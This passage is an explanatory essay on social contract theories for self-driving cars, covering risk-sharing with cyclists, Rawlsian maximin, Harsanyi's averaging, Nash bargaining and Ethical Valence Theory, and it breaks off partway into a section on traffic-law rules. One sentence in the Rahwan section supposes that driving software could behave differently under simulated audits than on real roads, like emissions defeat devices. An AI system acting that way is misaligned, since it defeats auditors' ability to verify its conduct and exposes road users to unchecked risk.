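# Modelling and measuring a social contract for self-driving cars that follow local ethical standards

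## What a social contract for a self-driving car would have to specify

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Because traffic always involves some danger, every speed, gap and path the software selects shifts risk among the passengers, people in other vehicles, and anyone walking or cycling nearby. One proposal is that the software should divide this risk according to a social contract, the terms on which people accept, or would accept, the risks and duties of sharing the road. Since laws and driving habits vary by location, such a car would use a local standard, which is a set of rules, weights and margins for the place where it is driving.

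Suppose a self-driving car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with another car coming the other way. It can pass closely within its own lane, move partly over the centre line to leave the cyclist more room, or wait until the oncoming car has gone. A common measure of the risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. With invented figures, the close pass might put 6 units of risk on the cyclist and almost none on anyone else, while the wide pass puts 2 on the cyclist, 3 on the oncoming driver and 3 on the self-driving car's passenger. The close pass then has the lower total risk (6 against 8), but the wide pass has the lower risk for the person most at risk (3 against 6). Waiting puts only 1 unit on the cyclist, so it is better than either pass on both measures. A car that considered only risk would therefore stay behind the cyclist for as long as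 necessary, and to overtake at all it must also give some weight to delay.

Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, used the same manoeuvre, crossing the line to give a cyclist room, to answer the objection that drivers rarely make ethical decisions. The manoeuvre transfers risk from one person to another, and for Goodall any such transfer involves ethics. Better equipment would not remove the problem, because at 100 km/h a passenger car needs three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry eight, and nobody can predict what everyone nearby will do in that time.

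### From sensors to a path

The software works in a loop. It uses data from sensors such as cameras and radar to estimate, with some uncertainty, each object's class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), position and speed. It then predicts where each object may go over the next few seconds, and a planner compares possible paths and selects one. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) found roughly the same steps in published ethical planning algorithms: sample possible paths, evaluate them against objectives and constraints, and eliminate candidates until one remains.

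Errors occur at every stage. Goodall notes that a car's sensors may detect a pedestrian correctly without showing whether she is about to step off the kerb. He also describes a driver who approaches a stationary queue at speed and swerves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until the swerve, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash, but a car that took evasive action every time would itself be a hazard.

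An ethical standard can affect this process only in a form that the planner can compute. It may be a rule (do not cross a solid line while a vehicle is approaching), a limit (discard any path that puts more than a given risk on the cyclist) or a weight (count each unit of risk to the cyclist twice). *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has a simple example of weights. In its "selfish" mode, the formula that scores a manoeuvre counts only the risk to the car. In its "ethical" mode, it counts the average risk to all road users and adds a penalty where the risk falls very unequally. Further weights could favour pedestrians and cyclists.

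According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), most published planning approaches either compute risk only from the vehicle's perspective or assume that everyone involved faces the same risk. That assumption is false for a collision between a car and a bicycle, where the cyclist faces more risk than the car's occupants.

### The social contract, from Hobbes to Scanlon

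Thomas Hobbes gave the social contract its modern form in *Leviathan* (1651), where people submit to a sovereign because without one they could not trust each other to keep any agreement. John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant reworked the idea. Philosophers then largely dropped it until John Rawls brought it back in the twentieth century. According to *Contemporary Contractarian Moral Theory*, the tradition is united by the view that norms and institutions are legitimate because they can secure, under the right conditions, the agreement of the people they govern.

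Few modern social contract theories depend on anyone having signed a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* gives them a common form. Imagined choosers, *I*, pick rules, *R*, in a specified setting, *M*. Their choice gives real people, *I\**, a reason to endorse and follow *R*, to the extent that they share the choosers' reasons or could come to share them. For a self-driving car, *I\** are the people in traffic and *R* is the local standard. The condition about shared reasons is the hardest to meet, because the imagined choice does not bind real people who would reason differently.

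Contractarians, of whom David Gauthier is the best-known recent example, assume that the parties to the contract are self-interested. They treat morality as a bargain, and they have to show that each party has a reason to make it and keep it. Contractualists build some morality in from the start. Rawls places his choosers behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which person they will be, and T. M. Scanlon looks for principles that no one could reasonably reject. Defenders of the self-interested model say that its results hold even where people behave badly. Critics reply that people who can count on some trust would find those results needlessly defensive. The same dispute applies to traffic. A standard based on the assumption that everyone will exploit a courteous car may be too defensive for a town where drivers wave each other through.

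A social contract for self-driving cars could come from traffic law, from custom, or from what people would accept under fair conditions. Traffic law is a contract enforced by police and courts. Custom is a tacit contract that people keep because others expect them to. What people would accept under fair conditions is hypothetical, so somebody has to work it out by argument or survey. These sources can conflict over how much room to give a cyclist. The law may forbid crossing a solid centre line, even where local drivers cross it as a courtesy to pass a cyclist more widely. People who didn't know whether they would be the driver or the cyclist might want more room than either law or custom gives.

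### The algorithmic social contract

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) applies the social contract to software. It starts from the older idea of a human in the loop, an operator who watches an automatic system, corrects its mistakes and answers for the harm it does. This works well where everybody wants the same thing from the machine, as when a pilot oversees an autopilot. But it does not settle how software in millions of cars should trade one group's safety against another's. Society would first have to agree on how to balance competing values and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Rahwan calls such an agreement an algorithmic social contract, meaning a pact among people that machines mediate. He names three gaps that hinder it.

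One difficulty is articulating values. Rahwan writes that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting a violation but cannot always state what they expect in terms an engineer can use. Goodall had already split this difficulty into two challenges. The first is to state society's values across a whole range of situations, although most research on morality studies single choices with known outcomes. The second is to translate those values for a computer, which lacks the human ability to discern and draw analogies. Goodall borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch lies across the lane. A reasonable driver with a clear view crosses the double line to get round it, while a car that follows the law to the letter waits until someone clears the road. Legislators could add an exception, but they would need to define "obstruction" and "safe" in ways that work for a perception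 system whose output is always uncertain.

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) survey 48 designs for ethical machines and warn that philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to implement, while computer scientists working alone may misread the theory they implement.

Rahwan's second gap concerns quantifying and negotiating trade-offs. Passengers buy the car or pay for the ride, so manufacturers have a reason to favour them over pedestrians, who may bear extra risk without having had any say. Regulators already make similar trade-offs when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent every crash but make driving impossible, so they choose a limit that people will accept and revise it as they learn more. In a self-driving car, however, the trade-off may be spread across many small design choices, and it can change as the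 software learns.

Verifying compliance is the remaining gap. Reading the source code of a learning system reveals little about how it will behave, so Rahwan proposes auditors who run the car through simulated traffic and check whether it shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists. He acknowledges that driving software might behave differently in a simulation, just as some diesel cars had "defeat devices" that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it lasted. Auditors would therefore have to watch the car on real roads as well.

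### Five items to fill in

The philosophy and the engineering together imply that any social contract for a self-driving car has to specify five things: who the parties are, what happens if they don't agree, what scale is used to compare outcomes, what rule determines the agreement, and what makes people keep to it. Each is hard to put into code for a different reason.

The parties to the contract include people who never chose to have anything to do with the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* defines ethical driving by its burdens and benefits for all road users. Feminist and race-conscious critics, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory*, argue that the traditional social contract may hide the subjugation of whole classes of people. A road contract based only on motorists' habits could do something similar to pedestrians.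 In software, the parties are only those the sensors have detected, so the planner would leave out a child hidden behind a parked van, even though her claim is as strong as anyone's.

The baseline is what each party could expect if there were no agreement. Hobbes used a state of nature, while James Buchanan and others start from the rules people already live under. For a self-driving car, the natural baseline is today's human traffic. Goodall, again following Lin, points out that total deaths might fall while deaths among cyclists rise. Cyclists would then be worse off than under the baseline and would have good grounds to refuse the agreement. But the baseline is a counterfactual, and evidence about it accumulates slowly. Goodall calculates that a car would have to cover 1.1 million kilometres without a crash, and 482 million without a fatal one, before anyone could say with 99% confidence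 that it was safer than a human driver. A baseline for one kind of manoeuvre and one group of road users would need even more detailed data.

The contract would also have to specify a common unit for a death, a broken leg and half a minute's delay. A planner can run with any figures, but the parties need a reason to accept them. Money is a bad unit, though an obvious one. Goodall shows that a car set to minimise the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely. Rawls made the problem easier for his choosers by giving them a single measure, primary goods, which are things that people want whatever else they want, but nobody has an equally convenient measure for traffic.

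The contract also needs a rule of agreement, because unanimous consent is out of reach in any real town. Rawls reaches a definite answer by removing the information that makes people disagree, so that everyone behind the veil of ignorance reasons alike. Gerald Gaus objects that this removes the very disagreement that made a contract necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, if the disagreement stays in, the parties may agree that several contracts are better than none but still rank them differently. That may be tolerable in political philosophy, but a car's planner cannot work from a set of acceptable standards, because it has to output one path.

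Rahwan mentions two ways to force a single answer. One is computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences. The other is Derek Leben's proposal to program cars with the choice people would make behind the veil of ignorance. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on much larger dangers from AI, suggests a more modest aim, which is a plan that all the stakeholders can accept while their beliefs and values still conflict. It compares such a plan to the standard bylaws that company directors sign before any dispute arises. Similarly, a town might agree on a passing distance without agreeing on why it is right.

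Of the items the contract must specify, compliance is the furthest from anything a planner computes. Hobbes relied on punishment by the sovereign, and custom relies on disapproval, such as honking and glaring. Neither deters software, so the pressure has to fall on the company that makes or operates the car. Rahwan sees no alternative until somebody finds a way to punish an algorithm. The people around the car have to comply too. If pedestrians learn that it always yields, some will step out in front of it, and a standard that looked fair when everyone agreed to it will gradually change in practice.

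### What the literature holds against each theory

A social contract is one of several possible bases for the ethics of a self-driving car. Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues (2023) compared them in a systematic review, *Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles*, which is also the second essay of Poszler's dissertation. They searched four databases, traced citations backward and forward, and selected 101 publications dated up to July 2023. They recorded features of each publication, such as discipline and method, and sorted the arguments into themes drawn from the texts. They excluded work on whether cars should make ethical decisions at all.

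The review compares six theories and sets metaethics apart, as a source of background questions rather than instructions for a car. Besides contractualism, the six are deontology (fixed rules and duties), virtue ethics (good traits of character), utilitarianism (the best total outcome), risk ethics (balancing and limiting risks) and descriptive ethics (what people say they prefer, or how they behave). Every theory drew objections:

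| Theory | Social | Moral or legal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Dangerous driving for the sake of a rule, such as never crossing a double line | One authority, possibly biased, decides what is right everywhere | No set of rules covers every case, and rules conflict |
| Virtue ethics | No agreement on which virtues count; reasons hard to trace | None recorded | No procedure for turning a virtue into a decision |
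| Utilitarianism | People hesitate to adopt such cars; riders might leave off helmets | Offsets one life against another and ignores fault | Needs knowledge of outcomes that the car lacks |
| Risk ethics | With no weight on mobility, the car simply stops | May shift risk to smaller, cheaper cars without consent | No agreed way to compare death with lifelong disability |
| Descriptive ethics | Preferences conflict and change over time | Some preferences discriminate by personal traits | Sensors can hardly detect many of those traits |

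One social objection in the literature is that a contractualist car would reward carelessness, because people have less reason to buy a safe vehicle or wear a helmet if cars protect whoever would come off worst. Such a car would also allow any number of severe injuries to prevent one death, and it might sacrifice its own passengers, which buyers may refuse to accept. The moral and legal objections are that it would steer towards the better-protected person because that person is more likely to survive, that it gives the worst-off too much weight, and that it ignores whether someone brought the danger on themselves by breaking the law. The functional objections are that the car would have to work out everyone's survival probabilities within seconds, from data it does not have, and that it would have no way to choose between two people whose prospects are exactly equal.

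Nearly all of these are objections to maximin, the rule that picks the action whose worst-off person does best, especially when it is applied to survival in an unavoidable crash. They are much weaker against a contract about passing distances, since few cyclists are likely to leave their helmets at home to gain a few more centimetres of room. Poszler and her co-authors also found points in contractualism's favour: the veil removes self-interested bargaining, the procedure is transparent, and in one study participants accepted decisions that followed maximin. They collected scholars' arguments but did not test how serious each one is, and they suspect the collection is skewed towards Western traditions, which is a real limitation for a standard that is supposed to vary from place to place.

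Because every theory it examines has problems, the review ends with a model that combines them. A cost function scores the paths, and rules and risk thresholds restrict which paths the planner may consider. A further layer supplies the numbers for both, using contractual methods, surveys and virtue ethics. For instance, people could judge a distribution of risk from behind a veil of ignorance, and engineers could take the weights from their answers. The authors leave open how much each principle should weigh, where the thresholds should lie and which rules should take priority.

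## Turning hypothetical agreement into a decision rule

Most proposals for turning hypothetical agreement into a procedure a planner can run deal with crashes the car can no longer avoid. They differ because they are based on different ideas of the agreement, and even a very small case shows the differences.

In an invented example, a self-driving car with one passenger is about to crash near a cyclist. If the car takes action A, the passenger's chance of surviving is 0.99 and the cyclist's is 0.70. If it takes action B, the passenger's chance is 0.75 and the cyclist's is 0.90. Action A gives more expected survivors (1.69 against 1.65), but action B gives a higher minimum chance of survival (0.75 against 0.70).

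### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a procedure for such cases in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He adopts Rawls's claim that self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin, and turns it into steps a car could carry out. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises the article and lists the steps in order.

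The car first lists the people involved and the actions open to it, and estimates each person's chance of survival under each action. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) suggests taking the estimates from records of past accidents. If one in 100 people of similar age and size survived being hit at 50 mph, and 95 in 100 survived at 10 mph, the car would use 0.01 and 0.95. He chose survival because it is one of Rawls's primary goods, so the car doesn't need data on what the passenger or the cyclist cares about.

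Next, the car finds the lowest chance that each action gives anyone. This is 0.70 under A, for the cyclist, and 0.75 under B, for the passenger. The car takes B because its lowest chance is higher.

The rule needs extra steps to break ties. If the cyclist's chance under A were 0.75, both actions would have a lowest figure of 0.75. The car would then set those figures aside ("mask" them, in Leben's term) and choose A, because the remaining figure is 0.99 under A and 0.90 under B. If the actions are still tied when no figures remain to compare, the car picks one at random. Leben added both the masking and the randomising to Rawls's rule.

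The blog post also describes a harsher case, in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes, it still hits them, and each has a 0.05 chance of surviving, while the passenger has a 0.99 chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance and each pedestrian has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin, the car should brake, because the worst-off person's chance of surviving is 0.05 if it brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. On average, about 1.2 of the five people would survive if the car braked, and almost 4 if it swerved. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, the car should swerve under maximin, although the expected number of survivors under each action would hardly change.

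Leben accepts this result. He argues that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive answers if followed consistently, and that people who didn't know which of the five they would be might find maximin attractive. The second claim is hard to believe as it stands, because someone with an equal chance of being each of the five would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved. Leben needs a veil that also hides how many people are in each position, and his book argues for one.

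He also answers the objection that survival isn't all that matters by suggesting that the payoffs could include quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health care that would favour the young. The car would then need medical information about strangers, which has obvious social drawbacks. Maximin also gives an advantage to whoever is least protected, but he thinks few people would neglect their own safety to get it, because such crashes are rare and precautions help everywhere else.

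The book also measures payoffs differently, as the change from what each person had before the car acted. Suppose one person starts with 12 units of some primary good and another with 34. One action would leave them with 33 and 48, and another with 28 and 59. Maximin favours the first action if payoffs are final amounts, because the lowest amount is 33 rather than 28. The gains are 21 and 14 under the first action and 16 and 25 under the second, so maximin favours the second if payoffs are gains, because the smallest gain is 16 rather than 14. Leben prefers gains and losses because he thinks it wrong to make one person worse off to benefit others.

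The choice between the passenger and the cyclist then depends on their starting points. If both had a 0.99 chance of survival before the danger arose, A lowers the cyclist's chance by 0.29 and B lowers the passenger's by 0.24, so maximin still selects B. If the cyclist started at only 0.90, A lowers the cyclist's chance by 0.20, and maximin selects A. Someone who was already in more danger would get less protection, which is an odd result for a theory that puts the worst-off first.

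### Keeling's objections

Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, denies that people behind a veil would choose Leben's rule. One of his objections, which he credits to Richard Pettigrew, is that Leben's payoffs are chances of survival, and although survival is a primary good, a chance of survival is not obviously one. Under A, the cyclist has a 70% chance of survival but will end up either alive or dead. Leben's choosers are therefore picking between gambles over a primary good, whereas Rawls's choosers are dividing up the goods themselves.

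Keeling also draws on the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. One of them, the Archimedean property, implies that a rational person would risk any outcome, however bad, for some benefit if the probability of the bad outcome were small enough. People cross a busy road to buy a newspaper, accepting a minute risk of death for a small benefit. Somebody who followed maximin would never cross, because maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely. If the people behind the veil satisfy the axiom, they have no reason to adopt maximin as their rule for choosing between gambles.

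Ties between one person and many raise a separate difficulty. Suppose one action gives one person a 0.10 chance of survival and five people a 0.90 chance, while the other gives the five 0.10 and the one 0.90. If masking removes every 0.10 at once, only 0.90s remain, and the car would choose at random between endangering one person and endangering five. Keeling notes that the complete form of the rule, which economists call leximin, would not allow this. Leximin compares the worst-off person under each action, then the second worst-off, and so on. Here the second worst-off person has a 0.90 chance under the first action and 0.10 under the other, so leximin protects the five.

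Leben's book adopts leximin and grants that numbers matter, but only when the losses are equal. If the lone person's low figure were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the car would again protect that person at the expense of the five.

Leben's best defence against the charge that maximin is irrational is his account of what the veil of ignorance hides. He developed it to answer an older opponent of Rawls.

### Rawls against Harsanyi

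The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil of ignorance but denied that it leads to maximin. He argued that people who don't know who they will be should treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone. A rational, self-interested person evaluates a gamble by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. When every position is equally likely, this gives the average of everyone's payoffs. People behind the veil would therefore choose to maximise average welfare, which is the same as maximising total welfare if the number of people is fixed.

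In the example, someone with an even chance of being the passenger or the cyclist would score A at ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.845 and B at ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.825, so A is the better choice under Harsanyi's rule.

Leben illustrates the dispute with six people and two distributions. In the first, everybody gets 10 units. In the second, one person gets 120 and the other five get nothing. Maximin favours the equal distribution, but the unequal one has the higher expected value, 20 against 10. Leben agrees with Harsanyi that self-interested people should go by expected value, and disputes only whether they have the information to calculate it. Behind what he calls a "thick" veil, they know which positions exist but not how many people occupy each. There might be five people with nothing or five million. Without those numbers they cannot work out the probabilities, so Leben thinks maximin is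 the safe choice.

He thickens the veil so that the choosers' interests become identical. If they knew that one person in 50 was paralysed, they could treat paralysis as a 2% risk and discount it, but without knowing the odds they would have to take the paralysed person's interests as seriously as anyone's. He also defends maximin on the grounds that it leads to cooperation in all the games he describes, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which maximising the total does not.

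The thick veil has a drawback, however. Leben himself describes the original position as one where a person has an equal probability of being anyone, which is the premise Harsanyi starts from. The car has also counted the people involved, whether one passenger and one cyclist or four pedestrians. Leaving those numbers out is a decision about which facts should matter, and it needs a moral defence.

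Caution doesn't justify maximin either, at least where the payoffs are chances of survival. A cautious person might well prefer a certain £10 to a one-in-six chance of £120, but the passenger and the cyclist each face only two outcomes, life and death. Someone equally likely to be either has an 84.5% chance of living under A and 82.5% under B, so even the most cautious person has no selfish reason to prefer B. Keeling's point about gambles matters most here, because once a chance of survival is treated as a gamble, a self-interested person behind a veil with known odds would choose the option with the highest average chance of survival.

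A stronger argument for B would appeal to fairness between two actual people, because under A the passenger is almost safe and the cyclist bears nearly all the danger. Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, and the same objection can be made to averaging over positions. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people behind the veil may use probabilities, and on whether a choice that is prudent for someone who could be anyone can justify the burden on the cyclist who actually bears it.

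### Nash bargaining and the no-agreement point

Rawls and Harsanyi both have people choose without knowing who they will be. In a bargain, the parties know who they are, and each compares an offer with what they would get without a deal, the no-agreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over this point. Options that leave anyone below it are excluded because that person would refuse. For the same total gain, the product is larger when the gains are more equal (2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1), and measuring one party's gains in different units does not change which option is chosen.

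If the no-agreement point is 0.60 for both the passenger and the cyclist, A gives gains of 0.39 and 0.10, with a product of 0.039. B gives gains of 0.15 and 0.30, with a product of 0.045, so B wins. If the no-agreement point is 0.70 for the passenger and 0.50 for the cyclist, the products are 0.058 for A and 0.020 for B, so A wins. The crash is the same in both cases, but in the second the passenger would fare better if the talks failed and the cyclist would fare worse. When both parties have the same no-agreement point, B wins if it is above 0.45 and A wins if it is below.

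If the no-agreement point is today's human-driven traffic, where cyclists are more exposed than people in cars, the bargain starts from that inequality and will tend to preserve it. A contractarian may accept this because the cyclist still gains from the deal, but a contractualist would say that a veil of ignorance should remove the car occupants' advantage.

All of these results depend on survival figures that no car can know precisely. If the cyclist's true chance under A is 0.76, an error of only 0.06, then A has the better worst case (0.76 against 0.75) and maximin picks A. The other rules can flip too:

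| Rule | Choice at 0.70 | True figure for the cyclist under A that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, with masking | B | 0.75 or more |
| Average | A | Below 0.66 |
| Nash product, no-agreement point 0.60 for both | B | Above about 0.72 |
| Nash product, no-agreement point 0.70 (passenger) and 0.50 (cyclist) | A | Below about 0.57 |

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, reasonable survival figures can be obtained. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) are less hopeful in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, because harm depends on things the car may have no data on, such as how the occupants are sitting and how strong a particular vehicle is, and the car's perception adds further error. Crash records also have gaps, because they come from a few countries and miss some collisions.

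If a designer responded by treating survival chances within, say, 0.06 of each other as equal, 0.70 and 0.75 would tie. Masking would then apply, and the car would pick A because 0.99 exceeds 0.90 by more than 0.06. The tolerance would therefore determine who bears the risk, even though it looks like a technical setting.

### Contracts that selfish parties would join

Nash's solution specifies which deal the parties should reach, but it doesn't make them keep it. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, study when a contract can do both. They define a social contract as a set of rewards and penalties that changes the payoffs of a game, and they set three requirements. Under the contract, self-interested players must choose actions that achieve the moral goal. The scheme must need no resources beyond what the game itself produces. Every player must like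 the new game at least as much as the old one, so that all would join voluntarily.

Suppose two cars meet where a road narrows, and each can be courteous or push in. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are courteous and 1 if both push in. If only one pushes in, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each car does better by pushing in, whatever the other does, so both push in and get 1 instead of 3.

To repair such a game, Davoust and Rovatsos first find the outcome with the highest total. Here it is mutual courtesy, whose total of 6 is 4 more than the cars would get on their own. Each car receives its old payoff of 1 plus half of this surplus, making 3. The scheme then divides the total of every other outcome in the same proportion, so when only one car pushes in, each gets 2. Courtesy is now the better choice whether the other car is courteous (3 rather than 2) or pushes in (2 rather than 1).

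They prove that a contract of this kind exists for every game if the moral goal is the highest total and the players can all predict how the original game would go. For any goal that differs significantly from the highest total, including maximin and the Nash product, they prove that some games have no such contract.

The passenger and the cyclist show why, if we pretend that they can trade survival chances like money. Suppose that cars take A when their owners decide. The total is then already at its maximum of 1.69, so raising the cyclist to the 0.75 that maximin requires would take at least 0.05 from the passenger, who would then have no reason to join the scheme.

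A weaker contract is possible when the original outcome falls short of the highest total, because the scheme can give the difference to whoever is worst off. But the difference may be tiny. If the original outcome were 0.99 for the passenger and 0.69 for the cyclist, only 0.01 would be available for the cyclist, who would need 0.06 to reach 0.75. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that the achievable share of the improvement can be arbitrarily small.

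This limits Leben's claim that maximin is the best solution to the problem of cooperation. It may be the best for people who have already gone behind the veil of ignorance, but passengers who know that they are passengers may prefer not to go behind it.

The positive result assumes that all the players know how the others decide, which Davoust and Rovatsos find more plausible for software than for people, since programs could share their code. It also assumes that players can transfer payoffs to each other. Car owners could compensate cyclists with money, perhaps through a toll, but they can't transfer a chance of survival.

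### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory is a framework into which a society can put its own moral views, rather than an attempt to find the one right rule. Everyone in or around the car has a claim on how it behaves, and the claim is stronger the more badly that person would be hurt. Each person also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public finds it to protect people of that kind. A moral profile sets how the car weighs the claims and valences of its passengers against those of people outside.

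The car estimates harm by multiplying the change in a person's velocity during the collision by a factor for vulnerability. In the worked example this factor is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of serious injury at that change in velocity. Risk counts as severe above a threshold, usually the point where the probability of serious injury reaches 10%. The threshold is 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for a frontal collision between vehicles. Because the car may not move exactly as planned, it also averages the harm over neighbouring paths. In most cases it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a manoeuvre going as intended.

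Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless doing so would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk. They test both in a simulated crash where the car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own passengers have the lowest.

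| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car runs over a young person and the "egoistic" car sacrifices its own passengers. Hitting the wall is now a severe risk to the passengers, and hitting the pedestrian is a severe risk to the pedestrian, so each profile reaches the limit of how far it favours one side and protects the other side instead. Anyone asked to approve a profile would need to see results like these, because the names suggest the opposite.

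The same reversal occurs with the passenger and the cyclist if the cyclist has the higher valence and any survival chance below 0.80 counts as severe risk. The altruistic profile rules out B because it leaves the passenger with a 0.75 chance of survival, so it picks A. The egoistic profile rules out A because it leaves the cyclist with a 0.70 chance, so it picks B. If the limit is 0.65, neither action breaches it, so the altruistic profile picks B and the egoistic profile picks A. With a limit of 0.72, both profiles pick B.

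Evans and colleagues consider the theory close to Scanlon's contractualism in three respects. The theory allows for several sources of moral reasons, including good results and a special obligation to passengers. It excludes appeals to how good an outcome is apart from what it means for anyone. It also compares individual people's claims without adding them together, so many small claims can't outweigh one large one.

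This last restriction does not settle the example, though. The cyclist is 0.20 worse off under action A than under B, while the passenger is 0.24 worse off under B than under A. The passenger has the stronger complaint if strength depends on how much a person stands to lose, but the cyclist does if it depends on how badly off the person would be. The ranking of valences also reintroduces some counting of people, since a vehicle or group with more people of high valence takes precedence.

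Scanlon's agent compares principles, whereas in this theory the car compares the claims of the people in front of it, using a principle its designers have already chosen. The designers have to work out whether anyone could reasonably reject that principle, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that someone might. They describe the result as a pluralist form of act consequentialism (judging each act by more than one kind of result) within contractualist limits.

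This division of labour makes the theory adaptable to different places. Local research could supply the valences, so a society that gives special weight to the old would get a different ranking from one that gives it to the young. The car could therefore also reproduce local prejudice. Evans and colleagues use age in their own sample ranking, though they note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects any distinction by age, gender or physical condition, which would leave little more than broad types such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

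In the later chapter *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) insist that the car makes no moral judgements. It runs a calculation that people have limited so that its effects do as little harm as possible. They also confine the theory to abnormal situations, such as unavoidable collisions and risky manoeuvres. They argue that in regular driving the car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, if necessary with extra constraints such as a lower speed near cyclists. That is doubtful if Goodall is right that even ordinary overtaking transfers risk from one person to another. A contract about passing distances would have to specify how much risk the cyclist must accept in regular driving, but the theory's calculation applies only in abnormal situations.

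### What people choose behind a veil

Psychologists have put real people in a rough version of the position Rawls and Harsanyi imagined. The vehicle studies grew out of an experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. Participants imagined riding in a self-driving car that could either stay on course and kill ten pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill the participant. They judged the swerving car more moral but would rather buy one that protected its passengers.

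Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) added a veil of ignorance to a similar case. According to *Moral Decision Making* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2021), participants had an equal chance of being any of ten people. Their chance of dying was 1 in 10 if the law required the car to swerve and 9 in 10 if it required the car to stay on course. They were asked to answer purely out of self-interest. Huang and her co-authors concluded that this reasoning favours the greater good, because saving more people also gives each participant better odds of surviving.

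Martin and colleagues object to a design in which participants are told to be selfish and the selfish answer is also the utilitarian one. They call swerving the "risk-averse" option, which is misleading because a 9 in 10 chance of living is better than a 1 in 10 chance whatever a person's attitude to risk. But their main criticism is sound, since a participant could reach the utilitarian answer without any thought for the other nine people.

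In their own experiment, Martin and colleagues gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, however many pedestrians there were. Each participant therefore had a 50% chance of dying whichever way the car went, so self-interest gave them no reason to prefer either option. Martin and colleagues report that people still preferred the car that saved the greater number. People were also more willing to buy it and ride in it, and the gap between what they called moral and what they would buy disappeared. Martin and colleagues attribute this to participants being able to see the crash from both perspectives, whereas Bonnefon's participants had only the passenger's perspective.

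If that explanation is right, part of the reluctance to buy such cars comes from the framing of survey questions. But the evidence for it is thin. The review comes from the group that ran the second experiment, and it reports the direction of the effects without sample sizes, percentages or independent replications. People's stated willingness to buy a car that isn't for sale is also weak evidence of whether they would actually buy one.

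Neither experiment can distinguish Rawls's rule from Harsanyi's. In both, somebody is certain to die whatever the car does, so the lowest survival chance is zero under either action and plain maximin ranks the actions equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the larger group, as the average does. A test would need a case like the passenger and the cyclist, where the action with the higher average survival chance has the lower minimum. Participants would have to judge it once with the odds of being each person stated and once with them hidden. If more participants chose B when the odds were hidden, that would support Leben's view that the choice of rule depends on how thick the veil is.

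## Reading the contract from traffic law

One can look for an existing agreement instead of working out what people would agree to behind a veil. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) argues that driving already has a social contract, made up of the traffic code, the court decisions that interpret it, and the duty of care, which is each road user's legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. On this view, a self-driving car that reliably observes the duty of care meets its ethical as well as its legal obligations.

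The proposal comes partly from the car industry. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), co-author J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, says he and his collaborators at Ford wanted to know whether the company's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving. They also wanted to know whether a car could ever be right to break a traffic rule.

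### Three ranked rules

D'Amato and colleagues give the car three rules, in order of priority:

1. Keep the duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. Actively avoid harm, even if this means breaking the traffic code.
3. Follow the traffic code.

The car obeys precise provisions of the traffic code, such as posted speed limits, as written. Where the code calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so", the car may choose a manoeuvre that helps it or other people make progress, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. For instance, if the code lets drivers enter the opposing lane only to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when the way is clear.

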